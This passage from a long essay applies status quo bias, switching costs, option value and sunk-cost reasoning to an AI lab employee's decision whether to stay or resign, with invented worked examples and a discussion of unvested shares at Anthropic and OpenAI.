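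In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) devised a similar story and wrote that comparing it with Nozick's "amounts to" the reversal test. Lifehacker Australia described its question about wages as a simpler version of that test. But both comparisons swap the starting point, as do the join-today question and the outsider's question about quitting. Unlike the reversal test, neither comparison involves raising and lowering a quantity or relies on local optima being rare.

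In the reversal test, a person must defend the current value of a quantity, whereas in a swap she must explain any change in her preference between two outcomes when only her starting point has changed. The swap is closer to Nebel's way of recognising status quo bias. In his neutral sense of the term, a changed preference would be good evidence of bias but wouldn't show that the preference was irrational.

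A swap can also reveal the opposite tendency, which the reversal test does not detect. Someone who would resign from the lab if she worked there, but would join if she did not, seems to prefer whichever position she isn't in.

A swap may change more than the starting point. In Weijers's story, a person at a conference learns that she has been living in an experience machine. She visits reality, discovers that almost none of her friends and family are there, and has to decide whether to go back. If she goes back, it may be because she is attached to the familiar or because she misses her family. Weijers acknowledges that the two stories differ in their risks and relationships, but argues that all the important differences are in what people already have and know.

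That reply doesn't quite work for someone making a decision, because some of what people already have is worth keeping. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) describes Smith's objection that earlier experiments with reversed scenarios treated relationships and social capital differently from Nozick's original. Smith's own experiments suggested that this difference could make status quo bias look considerably larger than it was. Weijers accepted the point but thought that some of the bias would remain.

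Weijers's remedy was to ask about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and half outside it. A lab employee could adapt this by asking, "A stranger with your skills and beliefs has spent half of the past four years at this lab and half at a university. She now has to choose one. Which should she choose?" Neither place is the stranger's status quo, and she would leave colleagues behind either way.

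### If the lab dissolved your team

Some employees may find it hard to imagine never having joined, since their friends, their skills and many of their opinions came with the job. They may find it easier to imagine losing the job. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test can serve as a model for a question to ask them: "Suppose the lab dissolves your team, and you find a job elsewhere and settle into it. A year later the lab re-forms the team and offers you your old job on the same terms. Would you go back?"

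The loss of the team corresponds to the poison in Bostrom and Ord's story, the new job to the gene therapy, and the lab's offer to the disappearance of the poison. If the employee would turn the offer down, she has some reason to think the new job would be better for her even if nobody had dissolved the team. If she would go back, her preference for the lab does not depend on her already working there.

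In this story the employee never has to resign, so she can't blame herself for leaving. If she stays in her current job mainly because she dreads that blame, she may notice that she would be relieved to hear her team was gone. That would be worth knowing even before she considers the offer to return.

The story only loosely resembles the double reversal test. The gene therapy restores people's previous level of intelligence, whereas a new job replaces the old one with something different. The story is another swap of starting point, though a more believable one. It also has the weakness Weidemann found in the original, because the lab has already forced the burden of leaving on her.

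She should also decide why the lab dissolved the team in the imagined case. If the lab's leaders closed a safety team because they thought it slowed them down, she might refuse to return solely because of what she had learned about them. A neutral cause, such as the closure of an office, is better.

Sometimes the swap happens in real life. The LessWrong post *seeing status quo bias* gives the example of clients who assumed they had to meet a lawyer in person until the pandemic made remote meetings normal. Similarly, an employee returning from several months of parental leave has been living without the job, and can notice how much she wants to go back before she settles into the routine again.

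### What to fix before answering

Two people can answer the join-today question differently because they imagined different offers. An employee therefore needs to settle several details before she answers, beginning with what the question assumes she knows.

She should use what she knows today, as Drucker's phrase "knowing what we now know" requires. If she uses only what she knew when she joined, she will find out whether she was right to join, but joining could have been right even if she ought to leave now. She now knows things that a real applicant could not discover, such as how managers react when someone raises a safety concern, so she should imagine an applicant who knows everything she does. Otherwise she may decline the imaginary offer only because outsiders have good reason to be wary of a company whose inner workings they don't know.

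It is harder to make her knowledge of the alternative the same in both cases. Nebel observes that people may keep a low-paying job partly because they know what it is like, while the alternatives are uncertain. In the story of the dissolved team, she has already spent a year in the other job. If she would stay there rather than return, but would not leave her current job today, the reason may be that in the story she knows the other job suits her. She could get some of that knowledge now by talking to people who work there.

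Seniority can easily distort the answer. Suppose a researcher has risen over five years to lead a team of twelve. If she imagines joining as a new recruit, she may say no only because a recruit would have little say in anything. But if she stays she will be leading the team, so she should imagine being offered her present post, including the trust and contacts that go with it. She earned that position in the past, but it affects what she can do next month, so counting it isn't sunk-cost reasoning.

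If she is deciding whether to recommend the lab to a student, she should imagine being offered the entry post. Comparing her answers for the two posts may also help her. If she would accept the senior post but refuse the entry post, her case for staying depends on her influence, and she should check that she has as much as she thinks.

The question should be about the lab as it is now. Nebel points out that an outcome can be the status quo by one criterion and not by another. A Coca-Cola drinker, for example, may be attached to the branding more than to the taste. Similarly, an employee who stays at a lab keeps the same employer, but if the lab has grown tenfold and changed its policies since she joined, she may no longer have the job she chose. An applicant would judge the lab by its present leaders, products and policies, and by where it seems to be heading. An employee who defends the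 lab as it was when she joined, or as it would be after a reform that nobody has proposed, is not judging the lab she would be staying at.

She also has to decide whether she is asking what would be best for her or what would be best for the world. People don't reliably stick to the question they are given. Nozick told readers considering his experience machine to set aside any duty to help others, but some people who refused the machine in a later survey cited responsibilities to others, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It may help her to write down the question and any considerations it excludes.

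Finally, she needs to name the best alternative she could realistically get, because almost any well-paid job looks worth taking compared with unemployment but not compared with a perfect job. Suppose she would love to run a university research group but has only a 5 percent chance of doing so, while a non-profit that tests AI models would very probably hire her at half her salary. Her alternative is then the non-profit, and she should use it whether she imagines starting inside or outside the lab. If she compared the lab with the non-profit when deciding whether to leave, but with unemployment when deciding whether to join, her answer might change only because the alternative had changed.

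For the researcher who leads a team of twelve, the full question might be: "Given what you know now, would it be better for the world if you accepted an offer today to lead this team, at this lab as it is now, or if you went to the non-profit?"

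## Reading the answer, with a worked example

Suppose the researcher who leads the team of twelve answers that she would rather go to the non-profit. Her answer doesn't show that she should resign, because resigning would put her through the trouble of leaving, while an outsider who turns the lab down avoids the trouble of joining. An unbiased person could therefore refuse to join a lab as an outsider, yet be right to stay if she already worked there.

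### When an unbiased person joins, stays or leaves

Let D be the value of the lab job minus the value of the best alternative, added up over the period she is considering. She measures value by her own moral and personal standards, so D can include her effect on the chance of a catastrophe as well as her salary and how much she likes her colleagues. Let c_J be the one-off cost of moving from the alternative to the lab, and c_L the one-off cost of moving from the lab to the alternative. D excludes both costs.

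Someone who works elsewhere gains D by joining but loses c_J, so she should join if D > c_J. An employee who leaves gives up D and also loses c_L, so leaving changes her position by −D − c_L. She should leave only if D < −c_L and stay if D > −c_L.

If c_J and c_L are both positive, the thresholds for joining and leaving differ. When D lies between −c_L and c_J, an unbiased outsider stays out and an unbiased employee stays in. This range of inaction has width c_L + c_J. Anyone whose D falls in it can consistently say "I would not join, but I will stay." Weidemann's objection to the double reversal test relied on the same kind of gap between keeping a therapy and choosing it.

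Changing jobs can involve large losses even when everyone acts rationally. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* that employers and workers both invest in training specific to one job or firm. An engineer who has spent two years learning how one lab's training systems fail would have to learn another employer's systems before she was as useful there.

The range also matters for someone whose view of her job has changed slowly, like the employee whose estimate of catastrophe rose from 1 to 10 percent over four years. Suppose D fell steadily as her estimate rose. Once D dropped below c_J, she would no longer have joined, but she had no reason to leave until it fell to −c_L. If she now realises that she would not apply today, she has learned that D is below c_J but not how far below.

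She learns more from a yes. If she would join despite the cost of joining, D is above c_J, so it is normally well above −c_L, and she should stay.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher judges her lab job to be worse than a job at a non-profit by 10 points a year. Leaving would cost her 15 points once, and joining from outside would cost 20. (All these figures are invented, and a point can stand for whatever she likes, so long as she uses the same unit throughout.)

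Over one year, D is −10. That is above −15, so she should stay, because she would lose 15 points by leaving and gain 10. Over two years, D is −20, so she should leave, because she would lose 15 points and gain 20. She breaks even at 18 months, when the difference between the jobs adds up to 15 points.

Her answer to the join-today question is no both when she ought to stay and when she ought to leave, because she would join only if D were above 20, and it is below zero however far ahead she looks. The answer is honest and unbiased, but it can't help her tell the two cases apart.

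The choice therefore depends heavily on how far ahead she looks, and she can easily choose the wrong period. Suppose she reconsiders her job every January and thinks only about the coming year. Each time, she would lose 15 points by leaving and gain 10, so she stays. After five years she has given up 50 points to avoid losing 15.

She wrongly assumes that staying another year avoids the 15 points she would lose by changing jobs. That would be true if she planned to retire at the end of the year, since she would never have to look for another job or learn to do it. But if she would move to the non-profit in a year anyway, waiting only postpones that loss, and she loses 10 more points in the meantime. She should count the whole time she would otherwise spend at the lab, and include the loss from changing jobs only if she would avoid it by staying.

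The cost of leaving can also change on a known date. Suppose 12 of the researcher's 15 points would disappear when a bonus is due in two months. By waiting, she would lose less than 2 points and save 12, so she should wait even if she is sure she wants to go. Coxon had a similar date two months away and did not wait. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He may have valued being able to say that, in which case giving up his unvested shares was not purely a cost to him.

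### The same example with a bias

Suppose the researcher overvalues staying at the lab by 12 points just because she already works there. She behaves as if D were 12 points higher than it is, so she leaves only when D falls below −27, rather than −15.

Over two years D is −20, so she stays and ends up 5 points worse off than if she had left. Her break-even point has moved from 18 months to a little over 32 months. If she expected to stay for four years, she would still leave, because D would be −40 and the bias is too small to make up the difference. A bias of this size changes her decision only if she expects to stay for between 18 and 32 months.

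A biased researcher with two years ahead of her now can't be distinguished from an unbiased colleague who will retire in one year, because neither would join and both stay. The join-today question may remove her bias, but that doesn't help, because she says no either way. Without the bias she sees that D is −20, and with the bias at full strength she would have treated it as −8, which is still far below 20.

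The 12-point error may not be in her opinion of the job. She might correctly judge that the lab is worse by 20 points over two years, but put the downsides of the move itself at 27 points instead of 15. That would be the same mistake, but harder to notice because it is reasonable to worry about those downsides.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between groups of people. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the health plans that Harvard University's employees chose in the 1980s, using new members as a control group because they had no status quo to favour. New members were in effect answering "would you join?", while existing members were answering "will you stay?" Among members aged 32 to 41, 12.4 percent of those who had first chosen a plan in 1985 or 1986 were in the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 33 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980.

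Samuelson and Zeckhauser took this as strong evidence of status quo bias, and it may be. But an established member who changed plan might have had to give up a doctor she had seen for years, and a new member did not face that loss in the same way. We would therefore expect some gap between the groups even if nobody were biased. When the university introduced a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 people moved to it from the standard version within a year, about 5 percent of everyone enrolled in any plan. In each of the next two years, fewer than 4 percent of members made any change. People seem to have moved more readily when they could keep what they valued, although Samuelson and Zeckhauser also thought the new version attracted them because it was familiar.

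By the same reasoning, if an AI lab surveyed its staff and half said they would not join today, this would show that D was below c_J for that half. That might worry the lab, but it would not show that they were staying out of bias.

### If switching were free

The join-today question combines two things she needs to know separately: which job is better, and how much expense and disruption a move would involve. A better first question is, "If you could switch between this job and your best alternative overnight, with no expense or disruption, which would you choose?" D is positive if she would choose the lab and negative if she would choose the alternative.

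If D is positive, she should stay, and she doesn't need to estimate the cost of leaving. If D is negative, she needs to estimate how much worse the lab job is per year and the one-off cost of leaving. Dividing the cost by the yearly difference gives the time it takes to break even. In the example, this is 15 divided by 10, or a year and a half. She should leave if she would otherwise stay at the lab for longer than that.

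She doesn't need to know what a point is, because only the ratio matters, so she could use money instead. Suppose that, if switching jobs took no money or effort, she would accept up to $100,000 a year less than the non-profit's actual salary to work there instead of at the lab, and that she would pay up to $150,000 to be spared the job search, the move and the first awkward months. These amounts match the example's figures if a point is worth $10,000. Anyone who finds it distasteful to put a moral difference into dollars can measure both quantities in something else, such as months of their own work.

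She could easily count an item twice. A lower salary at the non-profit recurs every year, so it belongs in D. If she also lists it as a cost of leaving, it counts twice in the lab's favor. The months she would spend learning new work are a cost of leaving, and they shouldn't lower her estimate of how good the new job would be after that. Some things people list as costs of leaving don't belong there at all, but which ones depends on which reasons for staying are good.

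Her answer to the free-switching question can still be biased, since she gives it while working at the lab. The story of the stranger who has spent half of the past four years in each place may help, as may asking a friend to estimate the leaving cost without knowing what she has said about the jobs. If she makes both estimates herself on the same evening, she may adjust one to justify what she already wanted to do.

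The free-switching question matters more when the moral stakes are high. Suppose an employee believes that staying for two years raises the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 800 deaths. On most moral views, avoiding a tedious job search and a smaller flat can't justify that. The burdens of moving are so small compared with D that the range of inaction almost vanishes, and the sign of D nearly settles whether she should stay. Someone who believes she lowers the risk by the same amount has as strong a reason to stay as this employee has to leave.

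The range is wider, relative to D, if an employee thinks she has almost no effect on the danger, perhaps because a replacement would do the same work just as well. It can also be wide if leaving would itself do some moral harm. If a safety project would collapse without her, that harm should be measured on the same scale as the catastrophe.

### What a refusal to return shows

In the story of the dissolved team, the employee would incur the cost of joining, c_J, if she took her old job back, so she should accept the lab's offer only if D > c_J. The story therefore gives her the same information as the join-today question, although c_J may be lower for someone who already knows the lab.

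If she would go back, D is above c_J and she should not leave now. If she would refuse, she has learned only that D is below c_J. In the worked example she would refuse whether she was considering one year or two, yet in the one-year case she would also be right to stay if she still had the job. She might refuse even when the lab job is better. If D were 5 and c_J were 20, she would be right to turn the offer down, but she would also have been right never to leave.

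She can't use the story alone to decide whether to leave, because in it she never has to choose to accept what she would lose by leaving. To decide about her real job, she has to add the 15 points back in.

Bias can also work against the lab, because the new job is her status quo by the time of the offer. If she overvalued it by 12 points, she would go back only if D were above 32, instead of 20. An employee who can imagine herself settled in the new job may imagine some of this attachment too. She can avoid most of these problems by changing the offer so that the lab removes every burden of returning and she knows both jobs equally well. But then she is just asking which job she would choose if switching carried no burden.

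### The four possible pairs of answers

An employee may say she would or would not join the lab, and she may decide to stay or leave. The table shows what each of the four combinations implies if she is unbiased and pictures the same job and the same alternative both times.

| Would she join today? | Will she stay? | What this implies if she is unbiased | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
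| Yes | Yes | D is above c_J | She imagined a better post than her own, or a worse alternative |
| No | Yes | D is between −c_L and c_J | Status quo bias, or an inflated cost of leaving |
| No | No | D is below −c_L | She underestimates the cost of leaving, or is too eager for change |
| Yes | No | Impossible, unless joining brings a one-off gain larger than c_L | She prefers whichever job she does not have |

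Someone who would join and will stay is consistent, but she can still be wrong about D for reasons unrelated to the status quo. For example, she may overestimate how useful her safety research is, and an outsider with the same belief would make the same mistake by applying.

The answer "no, but I will stay" needs the most examination, and the free-switching question is mainly for people who give it. If they would choose the lab when switching was free, they can end the test there. If they would choose the alternative, they are staying only because of what they would lose by leaving, and they ought to be able to say what that is and how many months in the better job would make up for it.

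Coxon resigned four months after joining. If he was unbiased both times, D was above c_J when he accepted the offer and below −c_L when he resigned, so it must have fallen by more than c_J + c_L. That would be a large change of mind for anyone with high costs of joining and leaving. Perhaps his costs were low, or perhaps he decided he had misjudged the company when he joined. His best alternative may also have changed, since he was leaving the industry and not just the employer.

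A large enough payment for joining can explain the seemingly absurd combination of joining and leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large stock packages that vested early, so some could sell the shares within months. Suppose a lab would pay a newcomer the equivalent of 45 points on arrival, and her joining cost is otherwise 20. Her c_J is then −25, a gain of 25 points just for joining, so she would join even with a D of −20 over two years. An employee who received such a payment long ago would get nothing more by staying, so with the same D and a leaving cost of 15 she should leave. To learn anything about the job itself, she should imagine an offer without the joining payment.

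### Waiting for news

So far D has been a known number. In practice the researcher is unsure how good either job will be, and she may learn more if she waits.

Part of this uncertainty is about what else is available. According to Samuelson and Zeckhauser, if someone can learn how good an option is only by trying it, the best policy is to keep the present option if it is good enough and otherwise try another. An employee who follows this rule will sometimes, without making a mistake, stay in a job that isn't the best she could have found.

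The other part is about how the lab will change. If she leaves now and the lab then improves, she may regret it, because she would have to go through the difficulty of joining again. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived a rule for companies that face a similar decision about when to build something they can't turn back into money. A company should commit when the cost of waiting another period is greater than the probability that the next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

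Resigning is a commitment of this sort if going back would be hard. Suppose that in three months the lab will decide whether to let outside evaluators delay its releases, and that the researcher with two years ahead of her thinks there is a 25 percent chance it will agree. If it agrees, the lab job will be better than the non-profit by 5 points a year, and if it doesn't, the lab job will be worse by 15. On average, the lab job is still worse by 10 points a year.

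If she waits three months for the decision, she loses 2.5 points. If she leaves now and the lab then agrees, she loses 15 points from leaving and another 8.75 from missing 21 months of a job that would have been better by 5 points a year. The total loss is 23.75 points, and there is a 25 percent chance of it, so the expected loss is about 5.9 points. That is more than 2.5, so she should wait, even though she would be right to leave at once if no news were coming. If the lab refuses, she should leave in three months.

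Now suppose that the decision is a year away. Waiting would lose her 10 points. If the lab then agreed, she would have only one more year of the improved job, so leaving now would have lost her 20 points. The expected loss from leaving now is 5 points, which is less than the 10 she would lose by waiting, so she should leave now, even though the same uncertainty is a good reason to wait three months.

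Bernanke concludes that uncertainty is a reason to wait and "see how things develop" only if something is likely to reduce it soon, and that possible news counts in favour of waiting only if it would make the person regret having committed herself. The chance that the lab will turn out even worse than the researcher fears is therefore no reason to delay her resignation, since she would then be glad to have left.

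An outsider has the same reason to hesitate before joining, so uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which people neither join nor leave. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit calculated the size of this effect for a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. If the price were constant, the firm should enter as soon as its profits would cover the interest on the entry cost. Because the price may fall, the firm should wait for a higher one. Once inside, it should accept some losses before leaving, because the price may recover. Dixit found that even small entry and exit costs can stop firms from entering or leaving over a wide range of prices.

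By his method, the researcher should require a much larger advantage before changing jobs if that advantage may change over time. Suppose that joining and leaving each subtract 15 points, and that she discounts the future by 10 percent a year. If the yearly difference between the jobs were permanent, she should move whenever the other job was better by more than 1.5 points a year, because 1.5 points a year forever is worth 15 points today. If the difference instead drifts at random, typically by about 5 points over a year, and is as likely to rise as to fall, she should move only when the other job is better by about 8.9 points a year. If each move subtracted only 1 point, the same drift would raise her threshold from 0.1 points a year to about 3.4.

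Readers can check these figures by solving h − tanh(λh)/λ = rc for the threshold h. Here λ = √(2r)/σ, c is the cost of either move, r is the discount rate and σ is the standard deviation of a year's change.

An employee could easily take too much comfort from this calculation, which assumes that the lab is as likely to improve as to get worse. Someone who expects the race between labs to intensify has less reason to wait. The kind of uncertainty matters too. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which extends this sort of analysis to a broad class of assumptions about how conditions change, confirms that the range tends to widen as the unrecoverable costs grow. But more volatility has no fixed effect on the range's width, and when changes last longer, well-established firms become more likely to leave. An employee might reasonably wait if her lab's safety team is short of computing power because of one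 product launch, but she has much less reason to expect a recovery if the lab has rewritten its policy so that the team will always come last.

She also has to estimate the harm of waiting correctly. Bernanke's companies lose some output or pay more for construction if they delay, and the researcher's loss of 10 points a year is similarly modest. An employee who believes her work brings a catastrophe closer has to include what she will contribute in the months she waits, which she can't take back if the news is bad. Before deciding to wait, she should be able to name the news she is waiting for, when it will arrive and which outcome would make her leave.

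## Past effort and unvested shares

An employee who lists what she would lose by leaving a lab may include the four years she has worked there and the shares she is due to receive next spring. Of the two, only the shares are a real loss, because the four years are gone whether she leaves or stays.

### Why past costs cancel out

According to the sunk-cost rule, a person should ignore costs she can no longer recover. This follows from arithmetic if she judges her options only by their future consequences. Let S be what she has already put into the job, F₁ the value of everything that will happen if she stays, and F₂ the value of everything that will happen if she leaves. If she subtracts the past cost from both options, staying is worth F₁ − S and leaving is worth F₂ − S. The difference is F₁ − F₂ however large S is, so whether she has put in one year or seven should not affect her choice.

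*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates the rule with two friends who plan to go to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest and the other paid $12 for his. When a blizzard begins, the contest winner decides the game isn't worth going out in the snow, but his friend insists on going to avoid wasting his money. The $12 is gone either way, and both would sit through the same game in the same weather. If they like football and dislike the cold equally, they should make the same choice.

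The past can still be useful as evidence. If an employee's managers have ignored safety warnings for seven years, they will probably ignore the next one. The rule allows her to use those years to predict what will happen if she stays.

### How strong is the evidence?

In their only field experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets to the first 60 customers at a university theatre. They randomly charged each customer the full $15 or gave a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, customers who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

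This is fairly weak support. Only 54 people remained in the final sample, and the early difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than a two-tailed test. People who had saved $7 also used about as many tickets as people who had saved $2, although they had paid less and so had less money to feel bad about wasting.

A questionnaire produced a much larger difference. Students imagined running a company that was 90 percent of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival had just begun selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money to finish the plane. When other students considered spending $1 million to start such a project, only 10 of 60 said yes.

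Some of that difference may be sensible, because a nearly finished plane can be worth something even though past spending produced it. The first group would have a $10 million plane after spending another $1 million, while the second would have only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and asked a third group about spending $10 million from scratch. Again 10 of 60 said yes, but this group had to spend ten times as much as the first to get the same plane. In a separate sample, students asked about the nearly finished plane gave it an average 41 percent chance of financial success. At those odds, spending the last $1 million would pay off if success brought in more than about $2.4 million.

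Arkes and Blumer considered another of their questions a purer case. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning their choice of the two trips in a radio contest, 44 of 86 still chose the $100 one. They had spent nothing, so sunk costs can't explain their choice. Perhaps many students in both groups assumed that the expensive trip was really better.

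The same problem weakens a finding about education. Economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester answered the ski question no better than psychology students. If the question doesn't isolate sunk costs, their answers can't show whether the lessons helped.

Later results are mixed. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reports that two of three studies Arkes published in 1996 replicated successfully. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a researcher tried three times to reproduce one such effect and failed each time. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a 2025 preprint, says the sunk cost effect is well documented in surveys but the behavioural evidence is "limited and inconsistent". It also reports two new experiments that support the effect.

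People often let sunk costs influence their answers to questions about imaginary money. It is much less clear how strongly years of work affect a real decision about a job, so an employee shouldn't assume that sunk costs explain why she stays.

### What past effort leaves behind

Whether an employee stays at a lab or leaves, she can't recover the years she has spent there or the effort she put into becoming a lab researcher in her own eyes. She might feel lost for a few months without that identity. That would be a reason to stay, but its strength depends on how bad those months would be, not on how long she took to build the identity.

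She can still use her skills, her colleagues' trust and her standing in the company, so they are not sunk costs. They are a reason to stay only if they are worth more at the lab than elsewhere. She could use her skill at debugging large programs at the non-profit, but knowing which of the lab's executives will listen to a warning would be of little use there.

Some assets count against staying. Suppose a pretraining researcher believes that faster AI progress is dangerous, and her experience makes her twice as productive as the person who would replace her. By her own beliefs, her skill makes it more harmful for her to stay, even though she may feel too good at the job to give it up.

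The join-today question removes the sunk years, but it overcorrects if she imagines joining as a new recruit, without these assets. Suppose that for a recruit, the lab job would be 4 points a year worse than the non-profit job, and that a team leader's standing adds 12 points a year. A team leader who imagines joining as a recruit will conclude that the lab job is 4 points a year worse, when for her it is 8 points better.

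Even if she imagines being offered her present post, she may value her standing at more than 12 points, because it is hard to forget how much she worked for it. The two friends in the blizzard held the same kind of ticket and differed only in what they had paid. She can make a similar comparison by imagining that she received her post, skills and contacts by luck last week. If she would then be less inclined to stay, her past effort is probably influencing her.

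It may also help to ask whether a colleague with the same assets should stay. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's project, the proportion of students who favoured finishing it fell from 85 to 64 percent. They found no similar difference with the ski trips, and considered the evidence about personal involvement inconclusive.

### Unvested shares are pay for future work

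An employee who leaves loses her unvested shares, just as she loses next year's salary. The lab will give her the shares only in return for work she has not yet done, though she may feel that they are already hers, especially if she can look up their price.

The total value of unvested shares can be misleading. Suppose she has $2.4 million in shares that vest in equal monthly parts over four years, or $50,000 a month. If she is deciding whether to stay another three months, she stands to gain $150,000, and the other $2.25 million is irrelevant unless she would stay to collect it. She should treat the shares as part of her monthly pay and compare that with what the other employer would pay. If she waits until she has nothing left to vest, she may never leave, because companies often grant new shares before the old grants run out.

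A single large vesting date is more like the bonus in the worked example. Anthropic's first vesting date, after six months, may be an example. If the first instalment covers all six months, someone who has worked for four, as Coxon had, would earn six months' shares for two more months' work, three times the usual rate. That could justify staying for those two months if doing so would do little harm. Someone who has passed that date has no such reason to wait for the next instalment.

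Unvested shares are also a personal benefit, which an employee has to weigh against any harm to other people. The employee whose next two years at the lab would, by her own estimate, cause an average of 800 deaths would receive $1.2 million in shares over that time, at $50,000 a month. Few people would think it acceptable to accept $1.2 million from a stranger for doing something with that expected result. Getting the money from her current employer, under a contract she has already signed, doesn't make it more acceptable.

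The comparison is closer if she would give the money away. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000. Her $1.2 million would save 240 people, still far fewer than the 800 her work could be expected to kill. If her effect on the risk were a quarter as large, the expected deaths would fall to 200, and the donation would save more people than that. This assumes she actually donates all of it, and many people would deny that saving some lives entitles her to endanger others.

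### Selling shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

An employee usually keeps her vested shares when she leaves, but she may not be able to sell them right away. Until recently, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI depended on occasional sales that their companies arranged. By June 2026 they had cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares, an average of almost $44 million each (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 19 November 2026). A typical employee probably has far less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median employee has worked there for only about nine months. If her shares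 vest evenly over four years, as is common at technology companies, she has received less than a fifth of her first grant.

Agreements known as lock-ups prevent most of Anthropic's existing shareholders from selling all their shares immediately. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), a group that includes current and former employees could sell up to 10 percent of the group's locked-up shares from the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts this at as many as 315 million shares. The lock-ups release more shares on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and after later earnings reports.

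The first release treated former employees the same as current ones, so a lock-up is a poor reason to keep working at Anthropic. An employee should check her own agreement, but if she can sell on the same dates after leaving, she gains nothing from her vested shares by staying. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, but if she expects them to recover, she can also hold them while working at a non-profit.

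On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would now leave. Someone who can sell $10 million of vested shares can more easily afford to give up another $1 million that hasn't vested. But a public price also makes it easy for employees to work out what they would lose by leaving.

Employees also receive a special class of stock, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so an employee who values it should count it as influence, not pay.

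OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but remains private, and its timetable has slipped towards 2027. Its staff therefore still depend mainly on company-organised sales to cash in their shares. In October 2025, about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Sellers had to have held their shares for two years and could sell at most $30 million each, a limit that about 75 people reached. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares in a later sale, at a valuation of $852 billion. Former employees could take part in that sale, but they have no guarantee of being included in the next one.

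An OpenAI employee therefore has more reason than an Anthropic employee to check how leaving would affect her vested shares. If leaving would only delay their sale, she should count the cost of the delay, not the full value of the shares.

### Acting for the sake of the past

Someone who thinks she should ignore sunk costs can still make use of her tendency to count them. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of a person who buys a ticket on Friday for a Saturday concert because she doubts she will go otherwise. Similarly, an employee who expects to lose her nerve about resigning could pay a deposit on a flat near her next job.

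The philosopher Thomas Kelly questioned the rule in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). What a person does now can change the significance of past events, though not the events themselves. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example in which other people have made large sacrifices for a worthwhile goal, and someone would prefer that their sacrifices "not be in vain". Those sacrifices will have contributed to a success if she completes what they began, but may have been for nothing if she gives up.

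Kelly's point is compatible with the arithmetic. S still cancels, because the employee can't recover the effort. But whether the effort was wasted depends on what she does next, and any value she places on that belongs in F₁ or F₂. This fits Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), which describes Kelly as mainly defending actions that people usually call honouring sunk costs.

Suppose a researcher has spent four years trying to make AI safer, and now believes her work mostly helps the lab build dangerous systems sooner. Staying would not make those four years worthwhile. If the systems caused a catastrophe, her effort would have contributed to what she wanted to prevent. She would have a better chance of making good use of those years by taking what she has learned to an organisation where she thinks it would reduce the danger.

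It makes little difference if other people made the sacrifices. Her colleagues may have turned down easier jobs to build a safety team with her, and she may feel that leaving would let them down. But they did it for safety, and if she is right about the danger, she can't honour their sacrifices by adding to it. If her colleagues think she is wrong, she should listen to their arguments, but their sacrifices are not evidence about the risk.

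Even if staying would give her past effort some point, her reasonable wish not to have wasted four years can't count for much against 800 expected deaths. That wish can also grow for bad reasons. Arkes and Blumer recall that some people opposed ending the Vietnam War before total victory because the lives already lost would have been wasted. Every further death strengthened that argument, whether or not victory was any closer. Similarly, each additional year at a lab gives an employee more past effort to justify.

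Kelly's argument is more persuasive when the harm is small and the work is nearly finished. Suppose the lab job is 10 points a year worse than the non-profit, and a researcher needs six months to finish a method for detecting deception in AI models. She would lose 5 points by staying. The finished method would be worth 3 points to the people who used it, and another 4 to her because her earlier work would not have been wasted. If she is sure to finish, the total benefit is 7 points and she should stay, though without those 4 points she should leave now. If she has only a 60 percent chance of finishing, the expected benefit falls to 4.2 points and she should leave now.

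## Reasons to stay where one would not join

A researcher six months from finishing a safety project has a reason to stay that no applicant has, because other people would lose something if she left. The drawbacks of leaving discussed so far mostly affect her, such as a job search and a few awkward months. Once they include harm to colleagues and broken promises, the range of inaction can be wide even for someone who cares only about what is good for the world. But such reasons are easy to invent, so she should know what evidence she would expect to see if they were real.

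### Colleagues and unfinished safety work

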